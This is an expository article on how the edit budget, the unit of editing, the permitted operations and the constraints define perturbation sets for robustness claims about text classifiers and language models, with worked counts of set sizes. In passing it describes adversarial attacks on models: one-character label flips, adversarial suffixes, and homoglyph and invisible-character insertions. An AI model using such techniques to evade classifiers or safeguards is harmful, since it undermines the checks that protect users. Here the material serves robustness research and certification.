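# Edit-distance perturbation sets for prompts, and how the edit budget decides what a robustness claim means

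## What a robustness claim within k edits says

A language model or text classifier is robust if small changes to its input do not make it misbehave. To make this precise enough to test or prove, researchers choose an original prompt and require correct behaviour on every prompt within a maximum distance of it, called the edit budget, k_max. They usually measure this by edit distance, the smallest number of single insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A claim that a spam filter is robust within two edits of a given message covers every message within that distance, and it is false if the filter fails on even one of them.

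Robustness to even one edit can be hard to achieve. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) made a one-character edit to each of four short news items that a classifier built on the language model BERT had labelled correctly. All four labels changed. Inserting a 2 into "Elections" moved a story about voting in Spain from World to Science and Technology, and the classifier assigned the wrong label a probability of 98.6%. Replacing the "y" in "today's" with a "K" moved a basketball report to World, though only narrowly (53.8% against 46.2%). Four examples don't establish a failure rate, but each one disproves a claim of robustness within one edit for that news item.

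### Characters and tokens

A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives to a language model. It is written as a string of characters, including spaces and punctuation, and a tokenizer cuts it into tokens before the model receives it. Tokens are pieces from a fixed vocabulary and range from a single character to a whole word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe byte-pair encoding, the standard way to build such a vocabulary. The procedure starts from individual characters (in practice, bytes), merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of training text into a new token, and repeats this step tens of thousands of times. The resulting vocabularies hold about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words become one token, while rare words split into several.

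A robustness claim has to state whether it counts edits in characters or tokens, because a typing error or a capital letter can change several tokens. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o treats "anyhow" in lower case after a space as one token, but splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into two, "Any" and "how". The examples below count characters.

### Edit distance and how to compute it

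An edit inserts, deletes, or replaces one unit. Many sequences of edits can turn one prompt into another, and the edit distance is the number of edits in the shortest one. It is also called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes.

Trying out every sequence of edits would take far too long. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, gave a method that avoids this by solving the problem for short beginnings of the two strings and building up from there. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of string A and the first j characters of string B. If one of the beginnings is empty, the answer is immediate: D(i, 0) = i, because i deletions remove everything, and D(0, j) = j, because j insertions supply everything. For all other cells,

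D(i, j) is the smallest of three sums: D(i−1, j) plus 1, D(i, j−1) plus 1, and D(i−1, j−1) plus c,

where c is 0 if the i-th character of A equals the j-th character of B, and 1 if it does not.

The rule works because the two strings can end in only three ways. Either the last character of A is deleted, which adds one edit to D(i−1, j); or the last character of B is inserted, which adds one edit to D(i, j−1); or the last character of A becomes the last character of B, which adds nothing to D(i−1, j−1) if they match and one substitution otherwise. The distance is the smallest of the three totals.

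The table compares two one-word prompts to a file assistant, "sort" and "store". The rows follow the letters of "sort" and the columns follow the letters of "store", with ∅ marking the start of each word, before any letters.

| | ∅ | s | t | o | r | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **∅** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **s** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **o** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **r** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
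| **t** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row "o" and column "o", for instance, gives the distance between "so" and "sto". Because the letters match, it takes the value diagonally above it, which is 1, the distance between "s" and "st". The bottom right cell gives the distance between the full words, which is 2. Tracing back from that cell recovers the edits: keep the "s", insert a "t", keep the "o" and "r", and substitute "e" for the final "t". "Store" is therefore in the set around "sort" only if the budget is at least two.

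Wagner and Fischer show that the time their algorithm takes to compute the edit distance between two strings grows with the product of their lengths. For two prompts of a thousand characters each, the algorithm fills in a table of about a million cells, which is little work for a computer. It is therefore easy to check whether a given prompt falls within the budget, but difficult to deal with the number of prompts that do.

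Their method also accepts other weights for the edits, which can change the distance. Jurafsky and Martin compute the distance from "intention" to "execution" as 5 when every edit has weight 1, and as 8 when a substitution has weight 2, treating it as a deletion plus an insertion. Robustness claims normally use a weight of 1 for every edit.

### The claim and its parts

With a distance in hand, the claim takes one line. For an original prompt x and a model:

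for all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k_max, the model behaves correctly on x′.

The original prompt x, the distance d and the budget k_max together determine the perturbation set, which contains every prompt x′ to which the claim applies. The set is centred on x. The distance defines what counts as a change, including the unit and the permitted operations, and the budget sets how much change the claim covers. The claim also needs a correctness condition definite enough to decide whether the model's output on x′ passed.

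Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider a classifier that gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. They require that the true label score higher than every other label on every x′ in the set. The margin is the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, so the claim holds exactly when the smallest margin in the set is above zero. *CERT-ED* (2024), a paper on certificates for text classifiers, instead requires that the label predicted on the original text keep the highest score, whether or not that label is correct. Under this second condition, a classifier can be robust on a text it gets wrong, as long as it predicts the same wrong label on every x′ in the set. Anyone comparing two robustness figures needs to know which condition each one uses.

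A chat model produces free text, so its developer has more choice about the condition. One option is an invariance claim, which requires the output, or some label attached to it, to stay the same across the whole set. Another is an absolute claim, which requires that no prompt in the set produce some forbidden output, such as working instructions for a weapon, even if the edits change what the prompt asks.

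The words "for all" mean that the claim covers every prompt within k edits, regardless of how unnatural or unlikely it is. At two edits, the claim is false for a model that answers correctly on 99.99% of the prompts in the set. This strict standard is useful when someone is deliberately looking for a prompt that fails. It is less informative about ordinary typing errors, where how often the model fails may matter more than whether it can fail.

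### Robust accuracy, attacks and certificates

The claim so far concerns one prompt. Researchers extend it to a test set by reporting robust accuracy at k, the share of test prompts for which the model behaves correctly on every prompt within k edits. At k = 0, each perturbation set contains only the original prompt, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, which the literature often calls clean accuracy.

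Computing robust accuracy exactly means running the model on every member of every perturbation set, which is rarely feasible, so researchers bound it from above and below instead. An attack searches a set for a prompt that breaks the model, and finding one disproves the robustness claim for that original prompt. A failed search doesn't prove the claim, because the attack may have missed such a prompt. The share of test prompts that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, since it includes all the robust prompts and possibly some that are not.

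A certificate is a proof that no prompt in the set breaks the model. Here success settles the matter and failure leaves it open: the proof method may be too coarse to establish something that is in fact true. The share of test prompts with a certificate is a lower bound. (Some certificates rest on random sampling and hold only with a stated confidence, so the bound inherits that qualification.)

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report all three quantities for small classifiers they trained on AG-News, a collection of news items in four categories. They ran an attack, a certification method and, where time permitted, an exhaustive check on the first 1,000 test items. The figures below are for the variant with the highest clean accuracy, 74.80%, averaged over three training runs.

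| Edits allowed | Survive the attack | Robust by exhaustive check | Have a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% |
| 2 | 46.47% | ran out of time | 13.93% |

At one edit, the attack overstated robust accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, or about one test item in a thousand, while the certificate understated it by more than 23 points. At two edits there is no exact value to compare with, and the experiment shows only that robust accuracy lies between 13.93% and 46.47%. It doesn't show whether the true value is again close to the attack's figure. That is a reasonable guess, but an attack that finds nearly everything among the one-edit prompts may do worse in the far larger set at two. The interval can be narrower. On a fake-news data set, one of the same authors' models had a certificate for 75.33% of test items at two edits, and 79.33% survived the attack, though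 that test used only 50 items.

### Why robust accuracy never rises with k

The perturbation sets are nested, because any prompt within two edits of the original is also within three. A model that behaves correctly on everything within three edits therefore does so on everything within two, and a prompt that breaks the model at two edits is still in the set at three. If the model is not robust on a test prompt at some k, it is not robust on that prompt at any larger k, so robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as k grows.

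A prompt's certified radius is the largest number of edits for which a certificate holds. The main theorem of *RS-Del* (2023), a paper on edit distance for sequence classifiers, guarantees robustness at every radius up to and including that one, so a single number per prompt is enough to draw the whole curve. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did so for 1,000 items of the fake-news set. One of their models had a clean accuracy of 95.90%, and the share of items with a certificate fell to 88.93% at one edit, 75.97% at two, 38.50% at four and 4.27% at ten. These shares are lower bounds on the model's robust accuracy, which may fall more slowly.

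Because the perturbation sets are nested, a result at one budget also bounds robust accuracy at others. The accuracy measured under an attack at two edits is an upper bound on robust accuracy at five, and the accuracy certified at five edits is a lower bound on robust accuracy at two. But a certificate at two edits does not guarantee robustness at three, and a model that an attack breaks at three may still be robust at two. "Robust accuracy" without a value of k therefore has no definite meaning, and a high figure at a small budget does not show greater robustness than a lower figure at a larger one.

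### Where the form came from

This way of stating robustness comes from research on image classifiers. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, credits the foundations to Goodfellow and colleagues and to Madry and colleagues, who worked in computer vision. A digital image of fixed size is a list of numbers, and a common robustness claim covers every image in which no number differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. This set is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm. The claim has the same parts as the one above, a centre, a budget and a correctness condition, but uses a different distance. The image budget lets every pixel change at once by a very small amount, while an edit budget lets only a few positions change but puts no limit on how much each one changes.

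Maloyan notes that the framework does not carry over easily to language models, because tokens are discrete and the model generates its output one token at a time. An image researcher can shrink ε until nobody can see the difference, but edits come in whole numbers, so the smallest nonzero budget is one edit. If a model fails at one edit, the only way to weaken the claim without making it trivial is to restrict which edits count. Insertions and deletions also change the text's length, while several proof methods from the image literature assume an input of fixed size. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give this as the reason earlier methods of this kind for text handled only substitutions.

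A single edit can also change what a prompt means, and therefore which answer is correct. A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a cat, so the original label stays correct throughout a small ball. But in a prompt, inserting an "a" before "symptomatic" turns "List treatments for symptomatic patients" into a request about asymptomatic patients. A model that gave the same answer to both prompts would satisfy an invariance claim, even though the answer would be wrong for at least one of them.

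## Defining the set of allowed prompts

"Within three edits" describes a definite set of prompts only once someone has fixed what counts as an edit, which edits the attacker may use and where in the prompt they may fall. *CERT-ED* builds two of these choices into its notation:

B_r(x; o, t) = the set of all texts x̄ with dist_{o,t}(x̄, x) ≤ r.

The parameter r is the budget, k_max, and o is the list of permitted operations, chosen from deletion, insertion and substitution. The parameter t is the attacker's tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the attacker edits. The edit distance counts only permitted edits, going from x̄ to x. If no sequence of permitted edits turns x̄ into x, x̄ lies outside the set at every budget.

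The attacker's tokenizer can differ from the model's. In the CERT-ED experiments, t splits text at spaces, so one edit adds, removes or replaces a whole word, while the classifier splits the same text into smaller tokens. This is sensible because most attackers type text and never handle tokens, but the budget then does not limit how many of the model's tokens change. Unless the claim also fixes a vocabulary, any run of characters without a space counts as one word, however long. CERT-ED assumes 50,265 possible words when it calculates the size of its perturbation sets, and notes that this number is part of the threat model, the description of what the attacker can do.

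In the formula, x is the text that reached the classifier, perhaps after an attack, and each x̄ is a candidate for the original. A claim centred on the original prompt instead covers the texts that an attacker could turn it into. With all three operations the direction makes no difference, because a deletion undoes an insertion and one substitution undoes another. It matters when the operations are restricted. If an attacker can only add words to an email, the set around the original contains longer emails. But a spam filter has only the email it received, so its certificate has to cover the shorter emails from which that one could have come. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call this second set the inverse ball. The inverse of an insertion-only set is a deletion-only set. The two directions are easy to confuse. CERT-ED's formula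 defines B_r(x; {del}) as x and longer texts, yet an appendix to the same paper treats it as the texts that deletions from x produce. Below, edits always lead from the original prompt x to an altered prompt x′.

### Characters, tokens or words

A change that is small when counted in characters can be large when counted in tokens, and vice versa. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives the example of a tokenizer that keeps "boston" whole but splits the misspelling "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". This one-character change amounts to three token edits, a substitution and two insertions. If the vocabulary also holds "chicago" as a single token, replacing "boston" with "chicago" takes one token edit but seven character edits.

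| Change | Character edits | Token edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| boston → bosfon | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| boston → chicago | 7 | 1 | 1 |

If k_max is 3 characters, the set contains "bosfon" but not "chicago". If k_max is 3 tokens, the set contains both, along with every prompt made by replacing any three tokens with others from the vocabulary. Lowering k_max to 2 tokens excludes "bosfon" but keeps "chicago".

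Real attacks differ as widely in how many characters they change. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, measured the character edit distance between original and altered news items in attacks on a BERT classifier. TextFooler, which replaces whole words, averaged 53 edits. Their own attack, Charmer, which edits single characters, averaged 3.7. A claim of robustness within ten character edits would cover a typical Charmer attack but not a typical TextFooler one.

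Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested random errors instead. They replaced each character with a random one at a given rate, or dropped each word at the same rate, and found that the character errors moved the token sequence 4 to 10 times as far. A text has several times as many characters as words, so equal rates mean several times as many character edits, and the figure is not a ratio per edit. But the mechanism they describe does apply to a single edit. Dropping a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, while changing one character makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word again.

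The number of token edits needed to make the same change to a prompt can depend on the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizer. They note that some tokenizers group digits in threes, so that "1337" becomes "133" and "7", while others split off every digit. Adding a 1 to the front of the number takes two token edits if digits are grouped, because the tokens become "113" and "37", but only one insertion if they are separate. A budget counted in each model's own tokens therefore allows different prompts for different models, so it is a poor basis for comparing them.

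*Say Anything but This* (2026) explains that several token sequences can decode to the same text, so an edit to the sequence may leave the visible prompt unchanged. The paper calls this a phantom edit. Maloyan defines the perturbation set over token sequences, so it includes sequences that the tokenizer would never produce from typed text. These sequences matter if the attacker can pass tokens to the model directly.

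A single character edit amounts to at most two word edits, and to two only when it adds or removes a space. For example, changing "boston" to "bos ton" replaces one word and inserts another. If any string may count as a word, every prompt within k character edits is therefore within 2k word edits, and a guarantee for 2k word edits also holds for k character edits. No fixed number of character edits is enough for every word edit, because a word can have any length.

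### Operations

A guarantee that covers only substitutions uses the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Inserting one word changes the length, so the new text lies outside the Hamming set at any budget. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover it, as *CERT-ED* points out.

The Hamming set lies inside the Levenshtein set with the same budget, because k substitutions are also k edits. The Levenshtein set can also contain texts that are outside the Hamming set but have the same length as the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of inserting a token at the start and deleting another at the end. Counted in words, "read the memo then reply now" and "now read the memo then reply" differ at all six positions, so their Hamming distance is 6, but their edit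 distance is 2. A certificate for five substitutions therefore doesn't cover this change, although a certificate for two edits of any kind does.

Leaving out substitutions has a milder effect. A deletion plus an insertion has the same result as a substitution, so every prompt within k edits of any kind is within 2k insertions and deletions.

Papers on typing errors also need to specify whether swapping two neighbouring letters counts as one edit or two. In plain edit distance, "form" is two edits from "from". The DeepWordBug attack, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), also counts a swap as two edits, while *Robust Encodings* (2020), a paper on defending classifiers against typos, counts it as one. At k_max = 1, the set around "form" includes "from" only if a swap counts as one edit.

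### Positions

Many prompts have parts that the attacker cannot change. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer against language models acting as classifiers, they placed the user's sentence between two fixed instructions and edited only the sentence. If p and q are the fixed parts, u is the user's text and ⊕ joins strings, the set contains every prompt p ⊕ u′ ⊕ q with d(u, u′) ≤ k_max. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) similarly puts typos into the problem text of exam questions and school mathematics but leaves the system prompt and the answer-format markers unchanged. For code-completion problems, it justifies such limits on the grounds that damage to the program's syntax could otherwise be mistaken for a reaction to the altered instructions.

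These sets are suitable for modeling an attacker who controls the user's message, but they do not cover a developer's later edits to the instructions, even a one-character edit.

Some attacks on chat models edit only the end of the prompt. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) writes the result as [G; S], a request G followed by an adversarial suffix S. If S has d characters, the whole prompt is exactly d edits from G, because d insertions are enough and fewer edits cannot add d characters. Every prompt made by adding d characters to the end of G is therefore in the set within d edits, but these prompts are a small fraction of that set. For example, the message "do not cancel my order" has 22 characters. With an alphabet of 26 lower-case letters and the space, 1,194 messages are within one edit of it, and only 27 of them (2.3%) add a one-character suffix. The 729 messages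 that add a two-character suffix are less than 0.4% of the 187,201 that two insertions alone can produce. The share keeps falling as d grows, because every edit in a suffix attack must be an insertion at the end.

A model that withstands every suffix of length d may still fail after d edits elsewhere in the prompt. A robustness claim with an edit budget smaller than d does not cover any suffix of length d. This is easy to overlook when the budget is small and the known attacks use long suffixes.

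### Extra constraints

Even with the positions fixed, the set contains many prompts that nobody would type, so researchers often narrow it further. *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2023) offers a general scheme with three parameters: a probability for each position, the share of characters that may change, and a list of permitted replacements for each character. An empty replacement is a deletion, and replacing a letter with itself plus another is an insertion. The probabilities guide the sampling of altered texts for training. For a claim about every prompt in the set, a position's probability matters only in whether it is above zero.

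Each constraint, like a smaller budget, removes prompts and so makes the claim easier to satisfy. Some constrained sets also use a different way of counting edits. *Robust Encodings* allows one edit per word, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. "The movie was miserable" may therefore become "thae mvie wis misreable", which is five edits away in plain edit distance, but not "th movie as miserable", which is only two away. Neither this set nor the set of prompts within two edits contains the other, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

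One such rule can greatly change how robust a defence appears. Abad Rocamora and colleagues examined defences that correct typos before classification. They report that attacks obeying all of the defences' assumptions succeeded as rarely as 0.96% of the time, but that relaxing just one assumption could raise this to 98.09%. They consider the assumptions unrealistic because even adding or removing a space can violate them. The same experiments refute any claim that quotes the low figure without the assumptions.

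*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* uses keyboard typos, in which an "a" may become q, w, s, z, x or a doubled "aa". That gives six options, compared with 25 for free substitution by lower-case letters alone. The doubled letter counts as an insertion in edit distance, although the paper describes its typos as free of insertions. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates typos from each language's keyboard layout. The layout therefore has to be part of the robustness claim, because the letters around "a" differ between French and English keyboards.

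*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested models on edited programming prompts and found that reversing one negation or swapping one unit can change the task. It therefore makes sense to protect negations, quantities and units from editing when making an invariance claim. Freezing the existing words isn't enough, because an edit can also create a new negation, and the paper records added and deleted negations separately. This reason for protecting words doesn't apply to an absolute claim.

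The set also depends on which characters the attacker can use. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's scripts, includes invisible characters and a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like the Latin "a". Altıntaş and colleagues use the Cyrillic letter as one of their test perturbations. Ma and colleagues cite experiments by Boucher and colleagues in which one imperceptible insertion markedly lowered a model's performance and three made most models practically useless.

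Many systems first normalise the text, converting variant forms of a character into a standard one. A common scheme, NFKC, turns a circled letter into a plain one but leaves a Cyrillic look-alike of a Latin letter unchanged. If the claim counts edits before normalisation, the set includes prompts with circled letters that the model receives as the original prompt. If it counts edits after normalisation, those prompts count as the original. "Character" also needs a definition, because replacing the Latin "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike is one edit in characters and two in bytes.

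Some researchers use a similarity filter, which keeps only those altered prompts whose meaning, as measured by a second model, stays close to the original. Maloyan computes an embedding of each text, a vector meant to represent its meaning, and defines the semantic distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. He warns that this distance depends on the embedding model. Changing that model therefore changes the set of allowed prompts, even if the prompt and the model under test stay the same. Passing the filter is also weak evidence that the meaning has survived. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of token-level attacks, the kind researchers use these filters for, changed the meaning of the sentence.

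### One set, fully specified

Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort customer messages. The fixed instruction "Label the message CANCEL or KEEP:" comes before each message. A customer writes "do not cancel my order", and the correct label is KEEP. The following choices determine the set of allowed prompts.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Centre | the customer's original message, after the fixed instruction |
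| Unit and alphabet | characters; 26 lower-case letters and the space |
| Operations | insertion, deletion and substitution, one edit each; a swap costs two |
| Positions | anywhere in the message, nowhere in the instruction |
| Protected word | "not" appears exactly once as a separate word |
| Normalisation | none |
| Similarity filter | none |
| Budget | k_max = 2 |

The rule about "not" applies to the finished message. A rule about which positions the attacker edited would be ambiguous, because different edits can produce the same text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give the example of "Hello", which becomes "Helo" if either "l" is deleted.

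With these choices, anyone can check whether a message belongs to the set:

| Message | Edits | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| do not cancle my order | 2 | yes |
| do nto cancel my order | 2 | no, "not" is gone |
| not not cancel my order | 2 | no, "not" appears twice |
| do not cancel my order! | 1 | no, "!" is outside the alphabet |
| do not cancel my order now | 4 | no, over the budget |
| do not uncancel my order | 2 | yes |

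The last message is a problem for an invariance claim because its correct label is now CANCEL. A customer who writes it has an order that is already cancelled and wants it to stay cancelled. Banning the word "uncancel" would remove this case, but finding all the others would mean reading hundreds of thousands of messages. Lowering k_max to 1 would also remove this case, but it would exclude "cancle", an ordinary typo that the shop would want its model to handle.

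## Counting the prompts within the budget

A developer can settle a robustness claim by running the model on every prompt in the perturbation set if there are a few thousand, but if there are trillions, the developer has to search the set or prove something about it. The set's size depends on the budget k, the length n of the original prompt, and the number V of different symbols an edit can put into it. A symbol is a character, a token or a word, depending on the unit of the claim. The set is always finite, as Chauve and Zhang (2025) point out in *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, because k edits can add at most k symbols, so no prompt in the set is longer than n + k.

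### Substitutions only

The count is simplest for an attacker who can only substitute. There are C(n, i) ways to choose i positions out of n, and each chosen position can take any of the V − 1 symbols that differ from the one already there. This gives C(n, i)(V − 1)^i prompts that differ from the original at exactly i positions. Adding these up from i = 0 to i = k gives the size of the set:

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i)(V − 1)^i

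Different choices of positions or symbols always produce different prompts, so the sum counts each prompt once. The result depends on n, V and k but not on the wording of the original prompt.

For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the set at k = 1 has 1 + 20 × 99,999 = 1,999,981 members. Allowing a second substitution adds 190 × 99,999², or about 1.9 × 10^12, because there are 190 ways to choose two positions out of 20.

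### One edit of any kind

Insertions and deletions complicate the count because different edits can produce the same prompt, as "Hello" and "Helo" showed. Deleting one symbol from a prompt produces exactly r different prompts, where r is the number of runs, or stretches of equal neighbouring symbols. For example, "Book" has three runs (B, oo and k), so deleting one symbol can produce three different strings.

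Insertions overlap in a similar way. Inserting another "o" before, between or after the two in "book" gives "boook" each time. Counting an insertion only when the new symbol differs from the symbol that follows it counts each result once. No result is missed, because inserting a copy of the next symbol gives the same result as inserting it at the end of that symbol's run, where a different symbol or nothing follows. There are then V − 1 choices at each of the n places before a symbol and V choices at the end of the prompt, for a total of (n + 1)(V − 1) + 1 distinct results.

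Adding the n(V − 1) substitutions, the r deletions and the original prompt itself gives the size of the set at k = 1:

(2n + 1)(V − 1) + r + 2

*Spheres of Strings Under the Levenshtein Distance* (Algarni and Echi, 2025) proves the equivalent formula for strings exactly one edit away, so its count excludes the original. The smallest useful check is the string "a" over the alphabet {a, b}. With n = 1, V = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives 6, and the six strings are "a", "b", "aa", "ab", "ba" and the empty string. For "do not cancel my order", with 22 characters, 22 runs and 27 possible characters, it gives 45 × 26 + 22 + 2 = 1,194, the figure used earlier for the shop's customer message.

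For the 20-token prompt, assuming that no two neighbouring tokens are equal, the set has 4,099,981 members. Of these, 1,999,980 come from substitutions, 2,099,980 from insertions and only 20 from deletions. Those 20 may include the prompt without its "not", so deletions can decide whether the claim is true even though they hardly affect the count. Random sampling from the set would produce one of the 20 about once in 205,000 draws.

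### Two edits and more

For larger budgets, we can estimate the count from the options for a single edit. A substitution can go in n positions and an insertion in n + 1, with about V possible symbols at each position, so one edit has about 2nV options. The order of the edits doesn't matter, so k edits produce about (2nV)^k / k! prompts, as long as n is much larger than k. For the 20-token prompt, this gives 8 × 10^12 prompts at k = 2 and about 10^19 at k = 3.

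A more careful count at k = 2 goes through the pairs of edits that bring in two new tokens, since each such pair contributes about V² = 10^10 prompts:

- Two substitutions: 190 choices of positions.
- One substitution and one insertion: 20 tokens to replace times 21 places to insert, less 20 duplicates, because inserting just before the replaced token has the same result as inserting just after it. That leaves 400.
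- Two insertions: 231 ways to choose which two of the 22 tokens in the longer prompt are new.

The total is 821 × 10^10, or about 8.2 × 10^12. All the pairs that include a deletion add fewer than 100 million prompts.

A robustness claim covers far fewer prompts when its edit budget is counted in characters instead of tokens. The table compares the 20-token prompt with a 100-character prompt, which is about the same amount of English text. The character alphabet is the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard. All neighbours are again assumed to be distinct.

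| | 20 tokens, V = 100,000 | 100 characters, V = 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions only, k = 1 | 1,999,981 | 9,401 |
| All edits, k = 1 | 4,099,981 | 18,996 |
| Substitutions only, k = 2 | 1.9 × 10^12 | 43.7 million |
| All edits, k = 2 | 8.2 × 10^12 | about 180 million |

At one edit the token set is about 216 times as large as the character set, and at two edits more than 45,000 times as large. Even three character edits allow about 10^12 prompts, fewer than two token edits allow. The count also grows with prompt length. Two token edits to a 1,000-token prompt, a modest size once a developer's instructions are included, allow about 2 × 10^16 prompts.

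Restricting which edits are allowed also shrinks the set, and the reduction multiplies with each edit. If a constraint leaves one option in a hundred for each edit, the set is about 100 times smaller at k = 1 and about 10,000 times smaller at k = 2. A rule that allows only keyboard typos, or a short editable field, can therefore shrink the set more than a slightly smaller budget would.

### Why the exact count depends on the string

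At one edit, repeated tokens hardly matter. If a prompt is one token repeated 20 times, deleting any of them gives the same result, so its set has 19 fewer prompts than the 4.1 million for a prompt with no repeats. At two edits the difference is large, mostly because different combinations of a substitution and an insertion can produce the same prompt. For example, inserting X after the first letter of "aaaa" and replacing the last letter with Y gives "aXaaY", and so does replacing the second letter with X and adding Y at the end. With "abcd", the same two procedures give "aXbcY" and "aXcdY". For one token repeated 20 times, these coincidences reduce the set from 8.2 × 10^12 prompts to 6.3 × 10^12.

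Knowing the number of runs isn't enough to correct for this. Algarni and Echi list all the strings at a distance of exactly two from various short strings of zeros and ones:

| String | Runs | Strings exactly two edits away |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 42 |
| 0001 | 2 | 47 |
| 0011 | 2 | 49 |
| 0101 | 4 | 55 |

Run lengths don't determine the count either. Over three symbols, 0100000 and 0122222 both have runs of length 1, 1 and 5, but the first has 446 strings at distance two and the second has 448. Algarni and Echi give an exact formula for a single repeated symbol at every budget. They leave the count open for strings with two or more runs when the budget is two or more, and explain that no general formula is known for the distance between even a string with two runs and an arbitrary string.

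### Automata and lower bounds

An algorithm can count the set for a particular prompt even without a formula. Schulz and Mihov, in *Fast String Correction with Levenshtein-Automata*, define a Levenshtein automaton as a finite-state machine that recognises exactly the strings within a given edit distance of a chosen word. It reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. For a fixed budget, they show how to build a deterministic version, in which each string follows only one path, in time proportional to the length of the word. Counting the paths that end in acceptance then gives the size of the set, because a string such as "aXaaY" counts once, however many pairs of edits produce it. Touzet (2016), in *On the Levenshtein Automaton and the Size of the Neighborhood*, uses a variant of this machine in a counting algorithm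 whose running time also grows linearly with the length of the word.

*CERT-ED* nevertheless uses a lower bound, on the grounds that the exact count takes a lot of computation and would raise the figure by only about one order of magnitude. The bound is based on *Unary Words Have the Smallest Levenshtein k-Neighbourhoods* (Charalampopoulos, Pissis and colleagues, 2020), which shows that among strings of a given length, one made of a single repeated symbol has the smallest set. The size of that set is easy to calculate. For the 20-token prompt at k = 2, the bound is the 6.3 × 10^12 above, about three quarters of the true size. The bound gets looser as the budget grows. For a long text with few repeated neighbours and a large vocabulary, the true size is about 2^k / (k + 1) times the bound, which is 1.3 times at two edits and 9 times at six, consistent with the order of magnitude given in *CERT-ED*.

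Chauve and Zhang prove that the condensed neighbourhood, a smaller set used in searching biological sequences, has at most (2V − 1)^k n^k / k! members. It leaves out every string that begins with a shorter string already in the set. A robustness claim must cover those strings too, because a model may behave well on a prompt and badly on a longer one that starts the same way. The full perturbation set can exceed the bound: for 0101 at one edit, the bound is 12, but the full set has 15 members.

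CERT-ED uses these sizes to compare certificates that use different distances. A certificate for two substitutions and a certificate for two edits of any kind have the same radius, but on the 20-token prompt the second covers more than four times as many prompts. The paper therefore reports certified cardinality, the number of texts a certificate covers, by analogy with the certified volume that researchers use for images. It gives base-10 logarithms because the numbers are so large. For the two certificates above, the logarithms would be 12.3 and 12.9.

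Comparing certified cardinalities is fair when two certificates cover the same text and assume the same vocabulary. It can mislead across different texts, because the count grows with text length even if the radius stays the same. News items in AG-News average 38 words, while articles in SatNews, a collection of satirical and real news, average 385. A radius of two words therefore covers about 100 times as many texts for an average SatNews article as for an average AG-News item. Certified cardinality also counts all texts equally, though nearly all of them are strings of words that nobody would write.

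### Checking every prompt

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give set sizes for real test sentences at k = 1, and these depend heavily on which edits are allowed. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues allowed only substitutions by neighbouring keys on an English keyboard. Under that rule, the largest set for any sentence had 206 members in SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, and 722 in AG-News. With deletions allowed, as well as insertions and substitutions using any character in the data, the largest sets had 33,742 and 85,686 members, 164 and 119 times as many.

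Sets of this size are still small enough for brute force, which means running the classifier on every member. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this at k = 1 on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. For each data set they used three variants of a classifier with a single convolutional layer and trained each variant three times. The average times per test item, from the fastest variant to the slowest, were:

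| Data set | Seconds per item at k = 1 |
|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| AG-News (news items) | 15 to 29 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 130 to 262 |
| Fake-News (news articles) | 972 to 1,224 |

The slowest Fake-News variant took about 20 minutes per article. The 1,000 items used for the other data sets would have taken two weeks at that rate, so this test used 50 articles instead.

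They list brute force at k = 2 as out of time without running it, because the set grows exponentially with k. Roughly, a set with N members at one edit has N²/2 at two, which is N/2 times as many. Suppose an AG-News item has 20,000 prompts within one edit. The set at two edits is then about 10,000 times as large, so brute force would take more than three days for that item instead of 29 seconds, and about nine years for 1,000 such items. A faster computer would help at k = 2 but would not get far with k = 3.

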